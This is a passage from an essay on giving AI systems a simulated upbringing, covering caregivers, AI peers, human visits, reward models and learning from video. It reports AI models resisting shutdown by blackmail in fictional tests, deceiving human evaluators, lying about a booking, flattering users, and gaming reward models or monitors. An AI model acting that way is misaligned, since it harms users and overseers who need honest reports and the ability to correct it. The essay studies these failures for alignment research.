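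El and Zou's audience saw the sales pitches but not the facts about the product. One pitch described a watch case as "silicone", although the product description did not mention the material. El and Zou note that real users could use outside knowledge to punish such inventions, which might reduce the problem. The false booking also depended on the simulation, since the conversation ended before the user tried to travel. If the simulated world had continued for years, the user would have come back angry after trying to travel.

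The drug case is harder to blame on the simulation, because some real people welcome bad advice. Williams and colleagues also point to a user study from the same year in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. Replacing every simulated companion with a person would therefore not fix this problem. Training simulators on records could even make it worse, since a model that closely imitates real parents will also imitate the ones who give in to tantrums.

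A real mother often can't tell who broke a cup, but the program that runs the simulated world can give a simulated mother an exact record of what happened. This departure from realism would be useful because she could then approve of an honest confession and disapprove of a convincing lie, which would make it harder for the AI to learn to seem honest instead of being honest.

Companions that always knew the truth would not solve everything, because a learner may find some other behaviour that nobody is checking for. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. An AI raised with such companions would also have had no practice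 at being honest with someone it could fool.

### Lessons that carry over to new situations

The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In earlier tests, Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of preventing this. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three such dilemmas for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, after training on different kinds of material.

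| Training material | Millions of tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 | 3% |
| A larger set with the same kind of reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

The advice was very different from the tests, because in the training conversations Claude only discussed a person's dilemma, whereas in the tests it had to act. Training on the advice still worked as well as training on nearly thirty times as much material that closely resembled the tests, and it produced better results on a broader automated audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that rewriting,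 the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In related tests, the benefits of the documents lasted through further training with rewards.

A language model wrote nearly all of this material, so a lesson can carry over to new situations even if no human wrote it. The experiments are mainly relevant to two ingredients of social experience, the reasons behind a correction and role models. They suggest that a simulated caregiver should explain why something is wrong, because examples of good behaviour had much less effect without good reasons. They also fit Byrnes's idea that an AI could learn honesty by admiring fictional characters.

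But Claude had already read a great deal of human writing. Kutasov and colleagues think the stories worked partly by changing its expectations of how an AI behaves, which it had probably picked up from science fiction. A brain-like AI that began with random connections would have no such expectations to correct, and might not understand the stories until it had lived for some time. The training also did not include a companion whose approval Claude could win by deception. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns rewards, so good stories would probably not make up for companions who are easy to exploit.

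Good behaviour did not always carry over to new situations, either. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved results on the tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a different name, perhaps because some of its good behaviour was tied to the character called Claude. An AI raised in a fantasy village might likewise treat the villagers well without seeing that it should treat others the same way.

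More varied training may help with this. Kutasov and colleagues took conversations in which users made harmful requests and added more complicated instructions and descriptions of tools that Claude did not need. Claude's behaviour in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster when it trained on these than on the plain conversations. Designers of an upbringing could similarly move the AI between worlds with different customs and different simulators, so that it could not rely on learning the habits of one set of characters.

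## AI peers growing up together

The AI's companions could also be AI peers, learners like itself. A peer begins life knowing almost nothing. Its innate drives make it want things for itself, whereas a language model only plays a character who does.

Designers could choose among three kinds of peers. They could put several copies of one learner into a world, where the copies would start out identical and become different only through their experiences. They could build learners of the same age with different drives and abilities, so that one was bolder and another easier to upset. Or they could bring in older AIs that had grown up in an earlier round and could help raise the newcomers.

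AI peers speed up along with the AI being raised, so the simulation never has to slow down for them. Each peer is another whole mind to run, but if Cannell is right about how much memory such agents could share, running thirty of them might take little more hardware than running one. However, they might also be very similar to each other.

### What equals can teach

Peers seem best suited to give-and-take, where role-played characters are weak. A peer that wants a swing has no reason to give it up, and it can refuse, push back, or hold a grudge until the next day. It also knows no more about the world than the AI does, so neither can simply tell the other the rules.

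Piaget thought children learn fairness from one another. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he asked boys in Neuchâtel and Geneva to teach him marbles, then asked where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Younger boys typically said the rules came from their fathers or other elders and that changing them would be wrong, although they broke them all the time. From about age ten, boys treated the rules as an agreement that the players could change if everyone consented, and followed them much more closely.

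Piaget explained this by two kinds of respect. A small child respects adults without expecting the same in return. He obeys their rules but doesn't have to understand them, so the rules remain external to him. Equals respect each other and can't give each other orders, so each has to offer reasons the other will accept, which requires seeing the game from the other's point of view.

Piaget's observations of marble games don't prove this, because a ten-year-old has had more years of thinking as well as more years of playing with equals. Elliot Turiel and others later found that even preschool children say hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, so some sense of right and wrong seems to come before much bargaining with other children. Piaget's boys also had parents, so his argument is about what equals add to an upbringing by adults, and we can infer little from it about an upbringing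 without adults.

A few children have grown up mostly among peers. In 1945, six orphans of about three came to England from the Theresienstadt concentration camp, where the adults around them had kept changing and they had mostly had one another. In 1951, Anna Freud and Sophie Dann reported that the children shared their food, could not bear to be apart, and at first hit and bit the adults who looked after them. Each child had learned to care about the other five but no one else. An AI raised with peers might likewise become devoted to them and not to people.

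### Monkeys raised with age-mates

*Biological Contribution to Social Influences on Alcohol Drinking* (Anacker and Ryabinin, 2010) reviews studies in which researchers raised infant rhesus monkeys in groups of four for their first six months, with no mother or other adult. The infants bonded with one another, but they were more fearful than monkeys that grew up with their mothers, and they explored less. They also had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, even on ordinary days, and the level rose further when researchers separated them from their companions.

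Some of the difference lasted. When the monkeys were about four years old, researchers offered them sweetened alcohol for an hour a day, four days a week. Those raised with age-mates drank significantly more than those raised by their mothers. When the researchers isolated the monkeys, the mother-reared ones began to drink as much as the peer-reared ones, whose intake did not change.

Fear is probably the easiest of these results to explain. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* (Zhang, 2017) describes the mother as both a protector, especially under stress, and a teacher of social behaviour. An infant monkey normally starts to explore at about two months, and from six months until puberty it spends most of its social time playing with peers, but it stays close to its mother throughout. A frightened infant in a group of four can only cling to another infant,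 which is probably frightened too.

Monkeys raised with peers instead of mothers play less than monkeys with mothers, even though they have had little to do except play with each other. Zhang also reports that monkeys with a disrupted early life tend to be less aggressive than usual as infants, more aggressive later, and low in social rank. Rank depends partly on knowing when to fight, because the group may shun a monkey that fights too much. However, the finding about rank covers several kinds of disrupted rearing, including total isolation, so it is weak evidence about peers in particular.

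Infant monkeys that always lived with another infant, but whose companion changed from time to time, behaved much like monkeys that grew up with their mothers in a complex social environment. Zhang mentions this result only briefly. If it is right, some of the harm may come from having the same few companions all the time, and designers could avoid that by moving AI peers between groups.

A recent correction shows that the label "peer-reared" has to be read carefully. In *Early social adversity modulates the relation between attention biases and socioemotional behaviour* (2021), Rayson, Massera and colleagues showed pairs of short videos to 21 young monkeys, 11 of which had grown up with their mothers. One video in each pair showed a neutral face, and the other showed either a threat or lip-smacking, a friendly gesture. The ten "peer-reared" monkeys looked at the threatening face more than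 the mother-reared monkeys did, and they showed almost no preference for the friendly one.

In December 2025 the same researchers published a correction (Rayson, Massera and colleagues, 2025, *Author Correction*). A computing error had counted some grooming twice and left out behaviour at the start and end of each observation. They also explained that six of the ten "peer-reared" monkeys had lived alone with an artificial mother, and only four had grown up in contact with other infants. They repeated the analysis with three groups and report that the results do not differ meaningfully. But with only four animals raised among peers, the analysis could reveal only a very large difference between having peers and having none, so the study provides little evidence about what peers contribute.

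Age-mates gave the monkeys companions to bond with and some play, but no refuge from fear and no one who already knew how to behave. Comfort in distress is therefore the part of social experience that AI peers of the same age seem least likely to provide. An older AI might do better if its own upbringing had gone well.

### Private conventions

Peers can also teach each other habits that nobody outside the group shares. A convention is a way of doing things that works because others do the same, such as driving on the right. Many conventions are usually possible, and agents that learn only from each other have no particular reason to settle on the ones people use.

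Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, demonstrated this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. Two players make and serve onion soup together, and both earn the same reward for each soup they serve. Some of the AI agents had practised with themselves or with other agents in training, while another had practised with a program that imitated recorded human players.

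The agents that had practised among themselves did very well with partners of their own kind and far worse with a second imitation of a human player. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they played as if everyone would walk clockwise at some points and anticlockwise at others. People had no such preference, so agent and person kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the other.

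Self-play, in which an agent practices with copies of itself, has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Those games are purely competitive, so an agent does better than it planned if its opponent does something unexpectedly foolish. But in cooperative tasks, an unexpected action by one partner can make the plan fail for both.

Sixty people then played with the agents. The agent that had practised with the human imitation did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the remaining two. Carroll and colleagues suspect the gap was smaller than in the simulated tests because people learned to work around the agents' habits. People who adapt to an AI's odd conventions may get on well with it without noticing how little it has learned about them.

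Conventions also arise in language. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned, in the cooperative card game Hanabi, to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, a convention no person would have understood. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trains a population of agents to understand one another without central control, and the agents develop their own linguistic conventions. AI peers might do the same even if their makers first taught them English, and the makers would then find it harder to understand what the peers said to each other.

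### The value of clumsy partners

Practising with a greater variety of partners helps an agent learn to cooperate. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents in Overcooked, each practising only with itself. They saved a copy of each agent at the start of its training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. A new agent then practised with all of these copies, so it met partners with different habits and levels of skill. The table shows the average number of soups the new agent and its partner delivered in simulated tests, with and without the earlier copies in the new agent's practice.

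| Partner in the test | Practised with all copies | Practised with fully trained copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar trained agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Most of the improvement came from practising with the earlier copies. Adding partners with different kinds of network brought no further gain. When paired with 114 people, the agent that had practised with all the copies also delivered more soups than agents trained in other ways, and people preferred it. One participant said that some agents seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got stuck until the person moved.

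One argument against raising an AI only among equals of its own age is that it would never learn to deal with someone slower or less skilled. People will be both to an AI that lives a thousand times faster than they do. Younger peers would give it some practice.

However, practice partners can differ in skill and habit and still all want the same things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so all the practice partners learned to make onion soup, though in different ways. When a person starts on a tomato soup, the agent that practised with these partners spoils it. AI peers with the same innate drives might differ in many ways and still leave the AI unprepared for human tastes.

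### Staying close to human play

The board game Diplomacy tests this in a setting that mixes cooperation with rivalry. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They need allies to make progress, but only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament in which one of several AI agents played against six people in each game. One agent, DORA, had learned from scratch by playing itself, and it does very well against copies of itself. In the tournament, it took 13% of the points, while an average player would take a seventh, or 14.3%. It came 32nd of the 43 players who finished at least five games.

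Two other agents came first and third, with 27% and 26% of the points. They too had learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from the way people play:

*value of a strategy = expected score − λ × distance from human play*

The larger λ is, the more the agent imitates people rather than pursuing points. During training, the agents modeled the other players as having various values of λ, which prepared them for both conventional and more calculating players. The margins of error were too wide to show that the agents were better than the best people. Three expert players, who did not know which agent was which, each picked one of these two agents as the one they would most like as a partner.

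Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that first imitated human games and then played itself with no such penalty. Its play gradually drifted away from people's during self-play. In a contest among AI agents, it scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two that kept the penalty. An AI that spent its first lived years with simulated people and the rest with peers might likewise drift away from human habits.

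### Getting on with strangers

Over the past two years, researchers have made agents better at cooperating with people they have never met. Earlier agents were brittle. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people left plates on several counters in the simplest of Carroll's kitchens, the agents stood in a corner or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, even though they could do every step of the job.

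One remedy is to have the agent work out what kind of partner it has. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that first learns several typical styles of play. During a game, it checks which style best predicts its partner's moves and adjusts its own play to match, adjusting again if the partner changes style. It did better than earlier agents when paired with unfamiliar people or unfamiliar AI partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) finds that practice with varied and imperfect partners also helps agents cooperate with people, though scores with people were generally lower than scores with other agents.

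Carroll and colleagues (2019) raised another possibility, which is to train an agent in many different kitchens. The agent couldn't memorise a route, so it might have to learn general habits that people share. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that this is only partly true. Agents that had each practised with copies of itself in many kitchens still developed different habits. For example, when holding an onion beside a pot, some preferred to use that pot and others preferred to walk on.

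Agents did best when both their partners and their surroundings varied during training. Zhang and colleagues had a new agent practise in many kitchens with several partner agents, including earlier, less skilled copies of those partners. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. When tested with a new partner in a new layout, agents that had practised in many layouts but with no other partners earned about half as much as agents that had practised with both. In two Overcooked kitchens, 73 people scored higher with the new agent than with any of five others, and they rated it the most adaptable. Moving an AI between worlds with different customs would therefore probably work less well if the same companions always moved with it.

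All these games last a few minutes, and the rules define what counts as success. A person and an AI that meet in ordinary life would also have to agree on what counts as success.

### Cooperation without care

Zhang and colleagues' agent also learned to adjust to its partner's skill. It had to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which depends partly on the partner's actions, and its internal state came to reflect how skilled the partner was. It dropped its onion in the nearest pot when the partner was skilled, but with a beginner it took the onion to a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would get made.

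In Overcooked, both players earn the same reward for every soup, so the agent gains from helping a beginner, though the same behaviour would look considerate in a person. An agent that cooperates only as a strategy will stop when helping no longer benefits it, whereas someone who cares about another person's welfare will go on helping, for instance when the other can never return the favour and nobody else will know. Helping always benefits the agent in Overcooked, so the game can't show which motive an agent has. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that an agent will respect its partners' preferences or welfare.

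Language models offer a better test, since researchers can put them in situations where helping requires giving something up. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play 200 rounds of games. In one game, each of three players can give up a point so that the other two receive 1.2 points each. Everyone gains if all three give, but each player does better by keeping the point. The researchers used seven families of small models and compared three versions of each: the original text predictor, a version trained on example answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards.

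The models cooperated less when they could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two. Cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the original versions, 8 in those trained on examples and 11 in the most fully trained ones. With the longer memory, the fully trained models gave up their point only 11.7% of the time in the game above, compared with 54.3% for the original versions. The original models may have been choosing more or less at random rather than being generous, since they gave just as often when the others received barely half a point each.

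The instructions told the models to aim for a high payoff in the long run, so their choices don't show that they are selfish by nature. When shown the same history, they also chose differently depending on whether they thought it was the last round, as one would expect of a strategist. Still, the effect of memory is a bad sign for peers that might remember each other for twenty lived years, because a shared past could make them wary of one another instead of loyal.

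*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) varied the goal given to five small language models. Each model had a store of energy, lost some with every token it produced, and earned more by answering exam questions. A model that ran out stopped working until another gave it some energy. When told to maximise the group's total energy, models donated to revive the others, and some ran out themselves as a result. These sacrifices served the goal the models had been given, though they also look like care. When told to maximise their own energy, the models rarely chose sabotage even where the rules allowed it, but some gave the others self-serving advice. Changing one sentence in the instructions was enough to produce this difference in behaviour.

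Language models are less good at the part of peer life that Piaget valued most. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which agents met unfamiliar partners to do things like haggle over a price or organise workers to act together. Some did moderately well at negotiation, but they struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. Peers won't teach each other much about fairness if they can't object effectively or don't listen. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) argue in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* that standard training inclines language models to ignore a partner's suggestions, even well-meant ones.

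None of the agents in these experiments had human-like social drives, so the results show what agents learn from each other when they are only pursuing a goal. A brain-like AI with innate sympathy could also learn to care about others by interacting with its peers, in addition to learning good tactics.

An AI raised among equals might treat its peers fairly because it cares about them, or only because anyone it cheats can retaliate. It would be hard to tell which, since the AI would behave equally well in either case until it met people who were too slow to retaliate. To find out in advance, designers could give the AI some companions who were weaker than it was and had nothing to offer, and watch how it treated them when it thought nobody would know. Zhang's review of monkey research suggests that this would be worth checking, because some monkeys with a disrupted early life repeatedly attacked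 helpless infants.

### When each generation raises the next

If AIs of the same age can't comfort or guide each other very well, older ones might. The reader who suggested the loving-family simulator to Byrnes had something like this in mind. Byrnes took the suggestion to mean that a finished AI would teach younger ones. He objected that if the finished AI had human values, someone had already solved the problem of making one that did. If its values were slightly off, he expected later generations to drift further from human values.

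The reader answered that the early generations would be much simpler than a general AI, so the job would not yet be done. There are other reasons to continue after a success, such as a better design of mind that needs its own childhood. The second half of Byrnes's argument is harder to answer, and a toy model makes it more precise:

*x(next) = (1 − a)x + error*

Here *x* is how far one generation's values are from human values, and *a* is the share of that deviation corrected before the next generation inherits it. The error is whatever goes wrong at random in each upbringing. Suppose it has a typical size (standard deviation) of 1 and is equally likely to go in either direction. Suppose also that the first generation's teachers had exactly the right values.

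Without correction, the typical deviation after *n* generations is √*n* rather than *n*, because some errors cancel out, but it never stops growing. Correction makes it level off at 1/√(2a − a²).

| Share corrected in each generation (a) | Typical deviation after 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 10.00 | none |
| 0.01 | 3.02 | 6.60 | 7.09 |
| 0.1 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
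| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Correcting a tenth of the deviation each time keeps it below 2.3 indefinitely. Byrnes's prediction therefore holds if nothing pulls the AIs back towards human values, but even a weak pull prevents endless drift. A hundred generations is plausible, because at S = 1,000, a hundred upbringings of twenty lived years each would take two years of clock time.

Having more teachers also helps if their errors are independent. If 25 such older AIs raised the young together, the average error would be a fifth as large, and after 100 generations without correction the group would typically be off by 2 instead of 10. Twenty-five copies of one AI wouldn't reduce the error, because they would all make the same mistakes.

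For simplicity, the model represents values as a single number, although an AI could become more honest and less kind at the same time. It also assumes that human values stay fixed, that each error is independent of the last, and that the correction always points in the right direction. It leaves out sudden failures, such as a generation that stops caring about its teachers.

The assumption that errors are equally likely to go either way is probably the most optimistic. Simulated people tend to be too agreeable, for example, and AI teachers might share a fault like this, which would push every generation the same way. If the average push is *b*, the deviation grows by *b* each generation without correction and settles around *b*/*a* with it. With *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, later generations would be about 5 units from human values, twice as far as random errors alone would typically take them.

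Peers can notice when they disagree, but they can't correct a deviation they all share, because it looks normal to each of them. In Diplomacy, the correction came from records of human games, which the agents used throughout their training. In a simulated upbringing, it would have to come from a similar outside source, most directly from contact with people.

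## Occasional human visits and recordings of people

People could supply that outside correction without raising the AI themselves. In a human check-in, a real person makes a live visit to the simulated upbringing. The visitor could keep the AI company, judge its conduct, or correct the simulated people who raise it. For instance, a visitor who noticed that the AI's simulated mother never says no could rewrite the mother's persona.

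If visits are rare, companionship suffers most, because a companion has to be present. A judge can watch recordings afterwards, and a correction to a simulated mother keeps working after the person who made it has left.

### A visitor every two and a half years

Suppose S is 1,000 and someone visits for an hour each day of clock time. The speed-up pauses while she is there so that she and the AI can talk normally. During the other 23 hours, the AI lives through 23,000 hours, or about 2.6 years. It is two and a half when she first meets it and five the next day. About a week later it has grown up, and in twenty lived years it has met a person seven times.

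This schedule is based on the visitor's day rather than the AI's, and the developers could easily improve it. Under the clock-time formula, each one-hour visit adds an hour to the total clock time, regardless of when it happens. The table shows the totals for twenty lived years at S = 1,000, with one copy of the AI.

| Lived time between visits | Visits in twenty years | Clock time, in days |
|---|---|---|
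| 2.6 years | 7 | 7.6 |
| A year | 20 | 8.1 |
| A month | 240 | 17 |
| A week | 1,043 | 51 |
| A day | 7,305 | 312 |

Monthly visits would add only ten days. The AI would age a month in the 44 minutes after each visitor left, so the visitors would have to work in shifts, but the AI could get to know a few people well.

Someone who visited for an hour each week would be present for only one hour in 168, and a visit on Saturday would do little to comfort an AI that was frightened on Tuesday. When the AI is badly upset, the program could instead pause the simulated world, call a visitor, and resume when she is ready, so that to the AI she would seem to have come at once. Five hundred one-hour visits would take three weeks in total. However, the AI might learn to get upset in order to see her, so she would also have to visit when nothing was wrong.

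Judges can watch recordings of the AI without slowing it down. Twenty lived years contain about 175,000 hours, and 44 people working forty hours each could watch 1% of them in a week. If they chose that 1% at random, their chance of seeing at least one of *n* brief incidents would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 10% for ten incidents, 63% for a hundred, and 95% for three hundred. So they would probably notice habitual bullying but miss a betrayal that happened only once.

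Live praise and blame would work badly at this speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes agents in Minecraft that learn from the reactions of a person watching them. People take a moment to react, so their feedback always concerns something the agent did slightly earlier. At S = 1,000, a one-second delay would be almost 17 minutes for the AI, and it might be praised for something it did later. Judges would have to attach each verdict to a moment in the recording or pause the simulation before giving it.

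Developers can correct the simulated people rarely, as long as they do it promptly. Suppose a simulated father begins to mock the AI just after the staff leave at six in the evening. By nine the next morning, the AI will have lived with this for 1.7 years. The developers could run the simulation only while someone was watching, which would stretch the upbringing from a week to 22 eight-hour shifts. They could also restore a copy of the AI saved before the mocking began. Better still, they could look for such faults in rehearsals before creating the AI.

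### Training a model to predict human judgement

Developers can stretch a small amount of human judgement by training a model to predict it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with simulated robots and Atari video games. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and a program selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
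2. A person decides which clip in each pair is better. This usually takes three to five seconds.
3. A separate network, called a reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that predicts the person's choices.
4. The agent learns to behave in ways that earn high scores from the reward model.

The scores relate to the choices by

*chance that a person prefers clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))*

where R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If clip 1 scores one point more, it is 73%, and with three points more it is 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for people answering at random a tenth of the time, since even an easy comparison sometimes gets a careless answer.

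People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons, the agents controlled most of the simulated robots nearly as well as agents that had learned from the true score. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no score existed, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make. For the Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

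Christiano and colleagues estimate that the reward model reduced the need for human feedback about a thousandfold, which matches a speed-up of 1,000. But it may take weeks of lived time to see whether an AI keeps its promises, whereas anyone can see within two seconds whether a robot has landed on its feet. In the experiments, once clips were long enough to follow, the time people took to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length, so a person judging promises would need either a great deal of time or a reliable summary.

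The method later became a standard way to train chatbots. People compare two answers instead of two clips, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Companies now also use language models to grade answers against written principles, and automatic checks for things like mathematics and code.

One well-known failure is that the agent keeps improving by the reward model's standards after it has stopped improving by people's. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this with a large model standing in for the human judges, so that they could always look up the "true" score. When they generated many answers and kept the one that a smaller reward model liked best, the true score followed

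*true gain = d(α − βd)*

where *d* measures how far this selection moves the answers from what the model would otherwise have written. The constant α describes how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its errors begin to matter. The gain is greatest at *d* = α/2β. If the formula holds beyond that, the answers are worse than the original ones once *d* exceeds α/β. Training with rewards also produced a rise and then a fall. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall.

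Reward models can learn people's weaknesses along with their standards. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A reward model trained on visitors' opinions of a charming AI child could have the same fault.

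Cannell would avoid some of this by hiding the judges' ratings from the AI, so that it couldn't learn from them how to please the judges. The judges could also read the AI's thoughts and compare them with its actions. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he proposes training narrow AI helpers to predict the human panels' ratings, so that a few judges could cover many worlds. The judges should expect scores to rise and fall during childhood, since many altruistic adults were once selfish children.

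This protects the test from the agent but not from the developers. If they try a hundred designs and keep the one with the best score, they may pick one that the helpers happen to overrate. They would need new human judges for the top-scoring designs.

### When the visits should happen

Developers with a fixed number of hours for human visits could spend most of them early, spread them evenly, or save them for moments of uncertainty. If Cannell is right that innate drives attach to whoever is around during a limited window, the visits should start early. Byrnes's view of continual learning is a reason to keep some hours for later, because whatever the AI learns from people in childhood may fade during years without them.

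Some experimental evidence suggests that judges should not stop early. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model had no data on situations the agent reached only later. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Similarly, judges who had seen an AI only as a toddler would have little idea what to look for when it was an adolescent.

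In Christiano and colleagues' usual schedule, people answered about half as many questions per unit of time once an agent had trained for twice as long. Applied to an upbringing, this would mean as many hours of human contact between the ages of one and two as between ten and twenty, a decline somewhat like that in human childhood. If 5,000 hours of visits followed this rule from the age of three months, the AI would have human company for almost nine hours a day until it was six months old, but for only 13 minutes a day after it turned ten.

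The remaining option is to call a person when a monitor is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on slightly different samples of people's comparisons between clips, then asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random, although it seems an efficient use of people's time. Models trained on similar data can also agree on a wrong answer. An AI that could tell which situations made the monitor uncertain might avoid them, or seek them out for company.

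It is probably safest to combine frequent early visits, a smaller number at random times throughout, and extra visits when a monitor raises an alarm. The simulation should stop as soon as the alarm sounds. Otherwise, if the person on call took five minutes to reach her desk, the AI would live another three and a half days.

### Learning by watching

At S = 1,000, an AI in the simulated world can watch a two-hour film in about seven seconds of clock time, and the film looks normal to it. Byrnes therefore suggests that a brain-like AI might do most of its social learning from video, perhaps by watching YouTube. He doubts that designers could leave out live interaction entirely, but he thinks it may be a finishing touch.

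Watching can be quite active. A girl who watches her uncle mend a fishing net chooses what to look at, guesses what he will do next, and later tries mending one herself. An AI could do the same with a recording.

People can also label video in advance, and Byrnes would use the labels to control whom the AI admires. He argues that people tend to imitate those they like or admire and adopt their values, and sometimes try to be unlike those they can't stand. Designers might be able to choose the AI's role models by adjusting how good or bad each person seems to it.

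Directly programming the AI to admire particular people would be difficult, because its idea of each person would be somewhere in a vast network that it had built for itself. Labelling the recordings makes this easier, since the program can then send the steering part a favourable signal when one of those people is on the screen. The AI might later lose its admiration, as people do when a hero disappoints them, and the designers might not want to prevent that.

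Byrnes relies mainly on David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which compares childhood across many societies. Lancy concludes that culture is rarely passed on through direct teaching. When adults do teach, it is mostly to manage children's behaviour, and they leave children to pick up survival skills for themselves. Byrnes infers that people in educated, industrialised societies overestimate how much instruction and feedback children need.

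This is good evidence that children can learn a great deal without lessons, but weaker evidence that they can learn without company, because a child who learns weaving by watching her mother also eats with her, quarrels with her and runs to her when hurt. Lancy's exception is also awkward for Byrnes. If adults who let children work out weaving for themselves still correct how they behave, conduct may be the one thing children don't learn well enough by watching. Byrnes replies that keeping a child under control has little to do with shaping the adult the child becomes. That may be true of telling a toddler to be quiet, but it is less convincing for telling her to share.

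An AI can learn something about values by watching people. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used a version of Overcooked in which one player has farther to walk and the other can help by giving away onions. They trained AI agents on the play of different cultural groups with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain people's behavior. Each agent learned how altruistic its group was and applied this in a new situation, according to I-LABS's *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*. However, this method makes the inferred reward the agent's own goal. A brain-like AI might learn just as accurately what people care about without caring about it, as a successful swindler does. In Byrnes's scheme, admiration would have to make the AI care about it too.

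### What young children learn from a screen

A well-known experiment on infants suggests that watching recordings of people can fail to teach anything. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, studied American babies at nine months, when infants become worse at telling foreign speech sounds apart. Over four weeks, one group had twelve 25-minute sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them, played with toys, looked them in the eye and used their names. A control group had the same sessions in English.

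The researchers then played one Mandarin consonant repeatedly and rewarded the babies with a mechanical toy for turning their heads when the consonant changed to another. The babies who had heard Mandarin were right 65.7% of the time and the control group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. After five hours of hearing Mandarin, the first group did about as well as babies who had grown up with the language in Taiwan.

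Other babies had the same number of sessions with the same speakers on DVD, with either picture and sound or sound alone. They heard about 50% more Mandarin than the babies with live speakers, but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

Part of the reason may be that the babies paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated attention at 3.5 with the live speakers, 2.8 with the video and 1.5 with sound alone. Attention can't easily explain everything, since the babies attended much more to the video than to the sound but learned no more from it. But the groups were small, with 10 babies completing the live Mandarin sessions and 15 the video ones. Kuhl and colleagues also ran the recordings as a separate experiment, so they did not assign babies at random to live or recorded speakers.

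A recording differs from a live speaker in that it is on a screen and can't respond. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff tested these differences separately by including video chat, which is on a screen but allows responses. They taught invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning movement, to 36 two-year-olds. The children were taught by a person in the room, a person on video chat, or a recording of her teaching another child. SRCD's *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers’ Ability to Learn Language* (2013) reports that they learned from the live person and the video chat but not from the recording. This suggests that responding to the learner matters more than being physically present, which favors simulated people over films.

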